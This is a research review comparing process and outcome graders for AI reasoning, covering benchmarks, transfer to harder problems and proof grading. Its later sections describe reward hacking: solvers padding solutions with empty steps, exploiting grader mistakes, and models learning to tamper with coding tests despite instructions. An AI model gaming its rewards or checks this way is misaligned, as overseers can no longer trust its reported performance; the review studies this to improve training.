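Lightman and colleagues attribute the strength of their process grader to easier credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution deserves the credit or blame for its result. Process labels show the grader where the first mistake is, whereas with outcome labels it has to work that out itself. The researchers add that the difficulty is greatest on hard problems, because almost every solution contains a mistake and marking another one as wrong gives the grader little new information.

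One can put rough numbers on this by counting bits of information. If half of the solutions to a problem are correct, an outcome label carries 1 bit. If only 5% are correct, it carries

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

because the label is nearly always "incorrect". Finding which of ten equally suspect steps is the first wrong one is worth another 3.3 bits, and the process label supplies them whenever a solution is wrong. On the easier problem, that adds 1.7 bits on average, so the process label carries about 2.7 times as much information as the outcome label. On the harder problem it adds 3.2 bits, and the ratio rises to about 12. These are upper limits, since some steps are more suspect than others and a good grader could guess the location of many mistakes.

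Credit assignment explains why graders trained on the same solutions do better with step labels. It also predicts a larger advantage on harder problems, but the breakdown by difficulty supports this only weakly, since the process grader led on easy problems too. Credit assignment is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The convincing wrong solutions in PRM800K may have mattered as much as credit assignment on easy problems, where the risk was one persuasive wrong solution among many correct ones.

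### A theorem on the other side

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions a grader trained on outcome labels doesn't need drastically more data as solutions get longer, even though the labels leave it to find the mistakes.

In their model, a solver takes $H$ steps. At step $h$ it is in a state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$, which earns a true reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. Process labels reveal every one of these rewards, while an outcome label reveals only their total,

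$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The learner has $n$ solutions with their totals and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions. It picks the candidate $\hat r$ whose totals fit best:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i \right)^2$$

This gives a score for every step, although nobody has labelled any. Now take any solver $\pi$, and let $J(\pi)$ be its average total reward under the true rewards and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its average under the learned ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a constant factor,

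$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The quantity $C$ measures how well the data cover what the new solver does. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new solver takes an action in a state to how often the solver that produced the data did.

$C$ concerns single steps, whereas previous analyses of learning from totals usually needed the data to cover whole solutions, a much stronger requirement. If a new solver is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each step, the ratio for any single step is 2, regardless of the number of steps. The ratio for the whole sequence can be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, with ten steps and can exceed a billion with 30.

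The proof must show that the single-step ratio is enough even though a learned reward function could score the first half of a solution too high and the second half too low, so that the errors cancel in the total. It uses states that many solutions pass through. Solutions that reach the same state by different routes can continue in the same ways, so each first half can be paired with many second halves. Errors that vary widely between solutions can't cancel in all of these combinations. If the totals are nearly right across the data, the errors before and after each commonly visited state must therefore vary little from one solution to another.

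The bound still grows with length. To keep the error fixed, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps can multiply the required data by eight. The phrase "no harder, up to polynomial factors in the horizon" allows for this growth, where the horizon is the number of steps. The bound is therefore consistent with the gap that Lightman and colleagues found between small graders trained on equal numbers of solutions. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms and not from outcome labels themselves, but needing eight times as much data would still be expensive.

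The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- **The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.** The total contains no other noise or error.
- **The true reward function is one of the candidates.** Otherwise the best fit could be wrong however much data there is.
- **The data come from a fixed earlier solver and cover what the new one does.** The result says nothing about collecting new data during training.
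- **Different solutions pass through the same states.** The argument about cancelling errors needs this.

The assumption about shared states is the hardest to meet with language models. The natural state for a language model is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues point out that in this setting covering the steps amounts to covering whole solutions, which is the demanding condition the theorem was meant to avoid. In practice a model surely treats differently worded beginnings as equivalent to some extent, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

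The theorem assumes that a solution's mark is the sum of the true rewards for its steps. This excludes lucky answers, where a solution contains a false step but still gets full marks. The assumption can be met by giving all the reward to the last step, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem then applies, but the learned reward measures whether the answer is correct and doesn't measure whether the argument is sound. Jia and colleagues mention lucky answers as a case where process labels help.

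Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to a solver's average total, not to the score of each step. If two actions always occur together, rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 produce the same totals as 0.1 and 0.3, so no amount of outcome data is enough to distinguish them. This is harmless when the goal is to train a better solver, but it matters to a reviewer who wants to know which step of an argument is wrong.

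### Other subjects

Most of the evidence for process graders comes from mathematics, and graders trained on mathematics transfer poorly to other subjects. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such graders on MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in 14 subjects. They sampled 16 solutions per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared weighted voting with plain majority voting.

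| Subject | Majority voting | Change with Math-Shepherd grader | Change with Qwen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

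With about 150 questions per subject, one question is worth 0.7 points, so most of the gains outside the sciences are noise. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) had reported a similar limit for a process grader trained with step labels only for mathematics. It consistently beat an outcome grader on MATH problems, but on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks, which of the two did better depended on the size of the grader.

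Zeng and colleagues then built VersaPRM, a process grader for many subjects. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, given the correct answer to each question, marked the first bad step in about 84,000 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, and the researchers trained a mathematics grader further on these labels. In law, VersaPRM improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen grader. (The Qwen figure is higher than in the table, probably because the number of solutions per question was different.) A grader trained on a random sample from all the subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics data, and was slightly better even at mathematics.

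The VersaPRM experiments compare process graders with each other and with majority voting, but not with an outcome grader. The improvement in law could therefore come from the step labels or from training on law questions. Lee and colleagues compared process and outcome graders directly. They adapted the same data and trained four graders from the same base model, covering both kinds of label and both kinds of output (a score in a single pass, or a written check followed by a verdict). They used the graders to pick the best of several solutions from five solvers.

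Among graders that score in a single pass, outcome and process labels did about equally well, which suggests that VersaPRM's gain in law came more from the subject matter than from the step labels. Among generative graders, outcome labels were clearly better. The generative outcome grader had the best overall results and wasn't notably worse than the others in any of the 14 subjects, while the generative process grader came last. The pattern held with two other base models and on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative graders did much better than the single-pass ones. The outcome version beat the process version for one solver and matched it for the other.

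Lee and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak results from process labels: the length of the solutions, errors in the labels, and the way they filtered the training data.

Length matters because a process grader judges every step, and its errors accumulate. If its error on the logarithm of each step's probability has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors are independent, the squared error on the logarithm of the product over $T$ steps is at least $\sigma^2 T$ on average. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this that allows errors at nearby steps to be correlated. They also prove that an outcome grader's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $T$, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that the variance of its error doesn't depend on $T$. Experiments are needed to find out whether long arguments are harder for outcome graders too.

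In the experiments, the process graders lost accuracy relative to the outcome graders as solutions got longer. Lee and colleagues also correlated each grader's improvement over majority voting with average solution length across 14 subjects. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative process grader, −0.06 for the single-pass process grader, 0.40 for the generative outcome grader, and 0.32 for the single-pass outcome grader. With so few subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be distinguishable from zero, so only the result for the generative process grader is convincing.

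Errors in the labels are probably just as important. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of the automatically labelled solutions by hand and agreed with the labels on 83% of those marked fully correct and 70% of those marked faulty. They estimate that about three-quarters of the solutions have the right labels. The outcome labels came from an answer key and have almost no such errors. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the single-pass process grader got much worse, but the generative process grader barely did, so label errors can't explain why the generative grader came last.

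Lee and colleagues blame that grader's results on their filter. Like Khalifa and colleagues, they kept only written checks whose step verdicts all matched the labels. Longer solutions have more steps where a verdict can differ from its label, so the filter removed many of them, and the grader trained on shorter solutions than it was tested on. Gains were smaller in subjects where the training and test lengths differed more (a correlation of −0.63). But when the researchers loosened the filter or improved the labels, the difference in length hardly shrank and the grader got no better, so this explanation is still unproven.

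Lee and colleagues' measure of success also favours outcome graders. They scored every grader by final answers, so rejecting a solution that contains an error but ends correctly counts as a failure for a process grader. They call these "aha" solutions, in which the solver recovers from an earlier mistake. In their test on ProcessBench, these made up 15.3% of all solutions, and process graders did particularly badly on them. But these are also lucky answers, and the ProcessBench experts had marked them as faulty, so a process grader that rejects one is applying the standard it was trained on.

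Some of these solutions surely recover from their mistakes, as did a third of the flawed physics solutions with correct answers that Yeadon and colleagues collected. A process grader that penalizes mistakes the solver later corrects has a real defect, and this will matter more as solvers write longer working with more false starts. In the other cases, the outcome grader gets credit for approving a bad argument. Final answers can't distinguish recoveries from bad arguments, and multiple-choice tests are likely to produce more bad arguments that reach the right answer by luck.

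Lee and colleagues tested whether their outcome graders were just recognising correct answers. They replaced the intermediate steps of the "aha" solutions with steps from other solutions and kept the ending unchanged. The outcome graders' performance dropped sharply, so they had been using the steps, though this doesn't show that they could tell sound steps from unsound ones.

They recommend a single-pass process grader when solutions are short and the step labels are clean, and a generative outcome grader when subjects vary or solutions are long. The generative outcome grader took over 100 times as long per solution as a single-pass grader (0.057 seconds against 0.0005), partly because it wrote ten checks of each solution.

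Process graders that cover many subjects may still improve. *ContextPRM* (2025) describes one that learns to judge whether each step follows coherently from the ones before, instead of whether it is correct in isolation, and reports larger gains outside mathematics than earlier process graders. For law and medicine, however, studies so far have compared nearly perfect outcome labels with step labels of which a quarter may be wrong. Lightman and colleagues used step labels from trained people to get their results in mathematics, but Zeng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had no comparable labels from lawyers or doctors.

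## Grading problems harder than those in the training data

People can label reasoning reliably only on problems they can solve or check, but they would most like to use graders on problems that have no answer key and where even experts struggle to follow every step. So it matters whether a grader trained on easier problems still works on harder ones. Lightman and colleagues split their results by difficulty, but their graders had trained on problems from every level, so the results don't test this. Labels also get less reliable as problems get harder, because more of the correct answers are reached by luck, and labeling steps by sampling endings marks more correct steps as wrong.

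Researchers can imitate this situation by hiding some of their labels. They train a grader on easy problems only, have it score solutions to hard ones, and then check its scores against the hidden labels. Sun and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on outcome, process and mixed graders.

### Training on levels 1 to 3, testing on levels 4 and 5

Sun and colleagues counted levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained their solvers and graders on easy problems only and used 500 test problems from all five levels. (Judging by the published percentages, 262 of the 500 were hard.) Solvers and graders both started from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Llemma had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, presumably including some harder than level 3, so the experiment restricted the labels to easy problems but not the model's knowledge,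 as would probably happen in practice too.

The researchers trained the process grader only on step labels for easy problems, which came from PRM800K. For outcome labels, they sampled 32 solutions to each question and checked the final answers, keeping the ratio of right to wrong between 1:3 and 3:1. They trained the outcome grader only on these outcome labels and the mixed grader on both sets together.

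According to the curves in the paper's appendix, the process and outcome graders were about equally good at choosing answers, with the process grader slightly ahead on hard problems. The mixed grader clearly beat both. With 1,024 solutions per problem from the 34-billion-parameter solver, using a grader to choose answers reached 52.5% accuracy across all difficulty levels, while majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%.

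A separate test of the 7-billion-parameter graders suggests why mixing helped. Half the examples in each column were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Judging single steps | Judging final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Mixed | 79.8% | 74.4% |

(The paper labels the first two rows as the outcome grader, but the second is evidently the process grader.) The mixed grader judges steps almost as well as the process grader and answers slightly better than the outcome grader. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label capture different aspects of solving a problem. But the mixed grader was also trained on more examples. Its outcome examples apparently came from the solver whose work it later judged, while a version of GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions. Either difference could account for part of the gain.

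When the researchers repeated the experiment with automatic step labels from Math-Shepherd, however, adding outcome examples brought no significant improvement. Their explanation is that Math-Shepherd's step labels already come from final answers, so more outcome information adds little. If this is right, a mixed grader's advantage depends on step labels from people or another source that doesn't use the answer key.

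The outcome grader transferred to hard problems almost as well as the process grader. Sun and colleagues found that the outcome grader agreed more often with the process grader than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues had seen something similar on grade-school problems. So the outcome grader had learned something about steps, although it still scored poorly at judging them, at 64.3%.

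### What weighted voting contributed

Weighted voting clearly outperformed best-of-N. The researchers suspect that best-of-N picked solutions the grader had scored too highly, because their solver was weak and the problems were hard.

One of their examples shows how voting helps. The problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel 1 kilometre. The right answer is 10 metres, but 139 solutions mixed up the units and got 36, while only 99 got 10. The mixed grader's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong solutions and 23.7 for the right ones, an average of 0.08 and 0.24 each. Even the right solutions scored low, but for voting to pick their answer, their average only had to be high enough to outweigh the difference in numbers.

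The advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that graders transfer to harder problems better than solvers do. But the most common answer to an easy problem is usually right already, so a grader has less to correct, which explains at least some of the difference.

Weighted voting only works when answers can be matched exactly, and two written arguments that a system is safe will rarely be identical. Grouping them by verdict would put every argument for "safe" together, whatever its reasons, so the method would no longer help to find a good argument. A grader of prose would normally have to use best-of-N, which gave the weaker results here.

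### Rewarding a solver on problems without labels

Sun and colleagues also used their process graders, which were trained on easy problems, to train solvers. The table shows how often 7-billion-parameter solvers got the right answer on a single attempt. One solver had learned from PRM800K solutions and the other from MetaMath solutions, which ChatGPT wrote. Both sets of solutions were limited to levels 1 to 3. All the versions trained with reinforcement learning used the same algorithm, PPO.

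| Reward during training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Final answers, easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Final answers, all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| Process grader on all problems, plus final answers on easy ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

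The best solver got 34.0% of all the test problems right, compared with 33.0% for the previous best, which was trained on every level. Nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems, although the paper presents it as a success for transfer from easy to hard. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 12.2% to 14.9% in one setting and from 14.9% to 16.0% in the other. Those gains are seven and three questions out of 262, and either could easily be due to chance.

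The process grader itself contributed even less, since with it the solver got only two more hard questions right in each setting than when rewarded only for final answers to easy problems. Another algorithm, iterative DPO, also reached 16.0% on hard problems in the MetaMath setting when trained on easy questions alone, but only 10.7% when the researchers added hard ones. PPO also did worse on hard problems when it was rewarded using their true answers than when those problems were left out of training. Perhaps the solver succeeded on them too rarely to learn much. This experiment is much weaker evidence for transfer than the results on choosing solutions.

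A smaller experiment used programming problems from the APPS set. An outcome grader chose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter solver, and both had trained only on introductory problems. On 300 harder "interview" problems, the chosen program passed every test 10.7% of the time, compared with 6.0% when the solver wrote one program by always taking its most likely next word. In another sample of 16 programs per problem, at least one program passed on 18.3% of these problems, so the grader probably found a correct program for somewhat over half of the problems where one was available. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three, which is too small a change to conclude much from. Outcome labels from easy problems evidently helped on somewhat harder code, but the study had no process grader for comparison.

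### Competition proofs and Hard2Verify

Level 5 of MATH is no longer hard for leading models, and many of the problems people now give them ask for a proof, which has no final answer to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test for graders from problems like these. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. Experts then spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked 58% of the steps correct, failing any step that built on an earlier mistake or used a result without properly justifying it.

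Graders face three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether a whole solution is free of errors, and naming the first wrong step. The score is

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the grader's accuracy on correct items and $b$ its accuracy on incorrect ones. A grader that accepts everything has $b = 0$ and scores zero.

| Grader | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
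| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen process grader, 72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen process grader, 7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| UniversalPRM, 7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |

The first five rows are general models that write out their checking, and the last three are process graders. The larger Qwen process grader scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 here. Weak general models failed by marking nearly every step correct.

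Harder problems may not explain all of the drop from 78.3 to 37.3, because other things changed too. The solvers are stronger, and Pandit and colleagues found that graders caught the mistakes of the weakest of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, most easily. The experts also applied a stricter standard for missing justifications than a process grader would have learned from most existing step labels. Prompts can also fail to transfer between benchmarks. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned for ProcessBench, which tells the model to be as critical as possible, failed to improve a small Qwen reasoning model on Hard2Verify.

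Pandit and colleagues also compared how well the three solvers write proofs with how well they check them. For each problem, they measured the share of a model's steps that the experts marked correct and the share of the same steps that the model later labelled correctly. The second number was nearly always higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. I don't think the comparison is strong enough evidence for that conclusion.

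A model that marked every step correct would get the same number both times, so a higher second number shows only that the model did better than it would have by approving every step.

Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score on single steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick readings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

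### Whether human step labels transfer to proofs

Solvers have improved greatly since these studies, and AI systems have now solved long-standing open problems. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct recent test of whether labels on ordinary problems prepare a grader to grade problems that hard. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter generative grader on two sets of step labels, using the same method and number of updates. One set was PRM800K, and the other was their own set of 10,634 proofs, which they labelled with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

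To label proof steps for training a grader, a language model writes each step in both ordinary prose and Lean's formal language. It gets no feedback from Lean as it writes, so its mistakes remain in the proof. Lean then checks the formal steps in order, and the first step that fails and every step after it count as incorrect. A second model uses the error message to try to separate mathematical mistakes from errors in the Lean code. The grader trains only on the prose.

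| Grader | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

The last two columns give balanced accuracy on whole proofs, where guessing scores 50. The untrained model probably scores below 50 on Hard2Verify because unreadable output counts as wrong. The grader trained on PRM800K beat the one trained only on Lean labels only on ProcessBench, whose problems are closest to those in PRM800K. Compared with no training, training on PRM800K's human labels also raised the score a good deal on Hard2Verify, but only slightly on IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded olympiad proofs. When the graders had to pick the best of several proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the one trained on PRM800K did little better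 than picking at random, while the one trained on Lean labels chose better proofs as the number of candidates grew.

Step labels on MATH problems transfer only partly to olympiad proofs. Difficulty may not be the main obstacle, since the datasets also differ in format. PRM800K contains solutions that end in a short answer, while the Lean set contains proofs. A fairer test of difficulty alone would train a grader on easy proofs and test it on hard ones.

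The Lean labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. The grader improved despite this noise. The method's main advantage is that harder proofs don't require more expert annotators, although somebody must first state the theorem in Lean and a model must be able to write the steps formally.

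The largest models score well on Hard2Verify, but their scores have not visibly improved in a year, even though models have become much better at solving problems. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 86.0 in October 2026, and GPT-5 had reached 89.7 on the same measure a year earlier. The two teams used different prompts, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that graders got worse.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

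*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Annotators usually stop at the first error, but in a long proof that is often a small slip well before the fatal one. Its experts therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a minor correction would fix.

The researchers scored each grader's verdict, and then scored it again with the added requirement that its reasons match the experts' analysis.

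| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated harmless omissions or unusual notation as errors. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, accepted most of the invalid proofs.

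Across 11 models, skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly with overall skill at grading them (rank correlation 0.21). Better provers rejected more invalid proofs (0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones.

Kong and colleagues also trained a grader, and compared rewarding it only for its verdict with rewarding it for both its verdict and its reasons. The grader rewarded for both scored 69.0 on 94 held-out proofs, compared with 66.4 for the one rewarded only for its verdict, a difference too small to rely on. Balancing the training data produced a much larger gain. Most of the expert-labelled proofs were invalid, so the researchers had models repair some and added the repaired versions as valid examples. Together with a rule that accepts a proof only if eight separate readings all accept it, this raised the score to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The researchers describe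 the result as generalisation to unseen proofs, a weaker claim than generalisation to harder problems.

### Grading without a model answer

Competition markers have a reference solution and a marking scheme, but nobody has either for an unsolved problem. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how much this matters. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. The two experts' agreement was 0.76. Every model tested stayed below 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

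Ospanov and colleagues also tried using older outcome and process graders to choose among 16 gradings by the same model. In most cases, these did no better than taking the most common grade. That isn't too surprising, since nobody had trained them to judge gradings, but it suggests that a grader trained for one task can't simply be reused for a harder one.

Breaking a proof into smaller pieces seems to help more. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module while assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the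 same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second, and this mismatch is easy to see when the two claims are side by side.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight readings, with or without the rewriting, but the rewriting reduced false alarms per proof by 28%. For one test on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues used AI-written proofs of problems that no leading model could solve when mathematicians released them. They kept 16 proofs on which all the expert referees agreed, with 24 errors in total. In a single reading, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the rewriting and 54% without, a difference of about three errors.

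Their other research test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced a correction. Even after eight readings, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and it reported several errors per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so the researchers could only put a lower limit on how often the grader was right.

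## Using the grader to train the model it grades

In most of the comparisons so far, the solver never learned from the grader's scores. When those scores are used as rewards, the solver learns to produce more of any kind of solution that the grader overrates, so a grader that ranks ordinary samples well can still fail as a reward.

### How training finds the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader gives full marks to any solution that contains a certain empty phrase, and the solver uses the phrase in one solution in a million. Best-of-100 would encounter the phrase on about one problem in 10,000, too rarely to affect measured accuracy. Training samples far more solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions in each, or 5.3 million in all. In that many solutions, the phrase would appear about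 five times even if training did not make it more common.

But training does spread it. DeepSeek used GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those whose reward $r_i$ is above the group's average, as TIPS does with checks. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one solution in a group of 16 contains the phrase and gets 1, while the others get 0, its advantage is 3.87 and theirs is −0.26. GRPO reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is within its group, whether the success is real or a grader's mistake.

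*VeriGate* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on MATH with the product of the Qwen grader's step scores as its only reward. The solver got 31% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 71% for the same solver trained with an answer check. On a set of hard problems, the grader's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat.

A second grader, trained on the Math-Shepherd data, correctly gave the solver's work a low average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the grader used in training. Comparing the two graders' scores is an easy test for reward hacking, though it fails if both make the same mistakes.

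### Padding and tampering

How a solver can exploit a step grader depends on the rule that combines the step scores. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as passes, so a grader trained that way should score a restatement of the problem highly. The table shows how the score of a solution with two doubtful steps, each scoring 0.6, changes when the solver adds eight restatements that each score 0.99.

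| Rule | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 9.12 |

Averaging or summing the step scores rewards safe, empty steps. Multiplying them slightly penalises such steps, but it rewards a solver for leaving out any step that the grader might score low.

The product doesn't fully prevent padding either. The VeriGate experiment used it, yet the wrong solutions that the grader rated highly had more words and steps than the other wrong solutions, and they shared certain stylistic words. Presumably the tidy layout raised the step scores enough to outweigh the drop in the product from the extra steps.

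An answer check doesn't reward padding, but a solver can exploit it in two other ways, by reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning or by interfering with the check. Interference is mostly a risk in programming, where the check runs the solver's code against tests and the solver may find a way around them. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models still learned to do so during reinforcement learning.

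Developers can often fix a weakness in an answer check once they know about it, for example by locking the files that contain the tests. A learned grader is harder to fix, because developers have to collect examples of the mistake and retrain the grader, and the solver may then find another mistake.

### Why DeepSeek did without process graders

DeepSeek did not use a learned grader of outcomes or steps for the reasoning tasks in R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that learned graders are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates training. The developers had tried process graders early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two further reasons they dropped them, which are that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate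 step is correct.

Without a grader, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reward combined an answer check with a check on the format of the response. So step labels aren't necessary for strong reasoning where a program can check the answers. Whether they could have helped is less clear, because an abandoned early attempt isn't a controlled comparison.

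Training against outcome graders can also lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek used learned graders to reward helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, published in May 2026, uses a process grader to fix a weakness of answer checks. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between a group of attempts at the same problem, so with an answer check it learns nothing when every attempt is wrong. If a solver succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. After one pass through the training data with an answer check, the 1.5-billion-parameter solver still failed every attempt on 40% of MATH problems.

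VeriGate uses the answer check whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, and the step scores only when all of them fail. In that case, step $j$ of solution $i$ gets credit for its own score and every later one,

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole solutions.

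The researchers also tested the parts separately. The table gives the plain average over six mathematics tests for the smaller solver.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Separate step scores only | 21.7% |
| Answer check first, then product of step scores | 26.7% |
| Answer check first, then separate step scores (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

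When the answer check comes first, even the product of step scores does better than the answer check alone. Scoring steps separately adds about a point to that result.

The gain over the answer check alone is 3.0 points for this solver and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline figures of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, in which small tests have a large effect. For example, the larger solver's AIME score rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem out of 30 but counts as a 50% improvement.

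VeriGate's advantages provably don't change if an exploit adds the same amount to every $c_{i,j}$ in a group or multiplies them all by the same positive number. The proof doesn't cover padding, because padding affects only the solutions that contain it. If scores run from 0 to 1, a restatement that scores 0.99 at the end of a solution adds 0.99 to the credit of every earlier step. The solver can exploit this only on problems where every attempt fails, but those are also the problems where a grader is least reliable.

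On the hard problems, the second grader scored VeriGate's solutions much higher than those of the solver trained on the product (0.14 compared with 0.03). About the same small share of each set was correct (1.6% and 1.7%), so the higher score may reflect better reasoning or only the kind of reasoning that this grader scores higher.

### Small models and data analysis

A comparison from July 2026 looks more favourable to process rewards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using the reward

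$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

with five values of $\lambda$. The process reward is the share of the solver's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Weight on steps ($\lambda$) | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
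| 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

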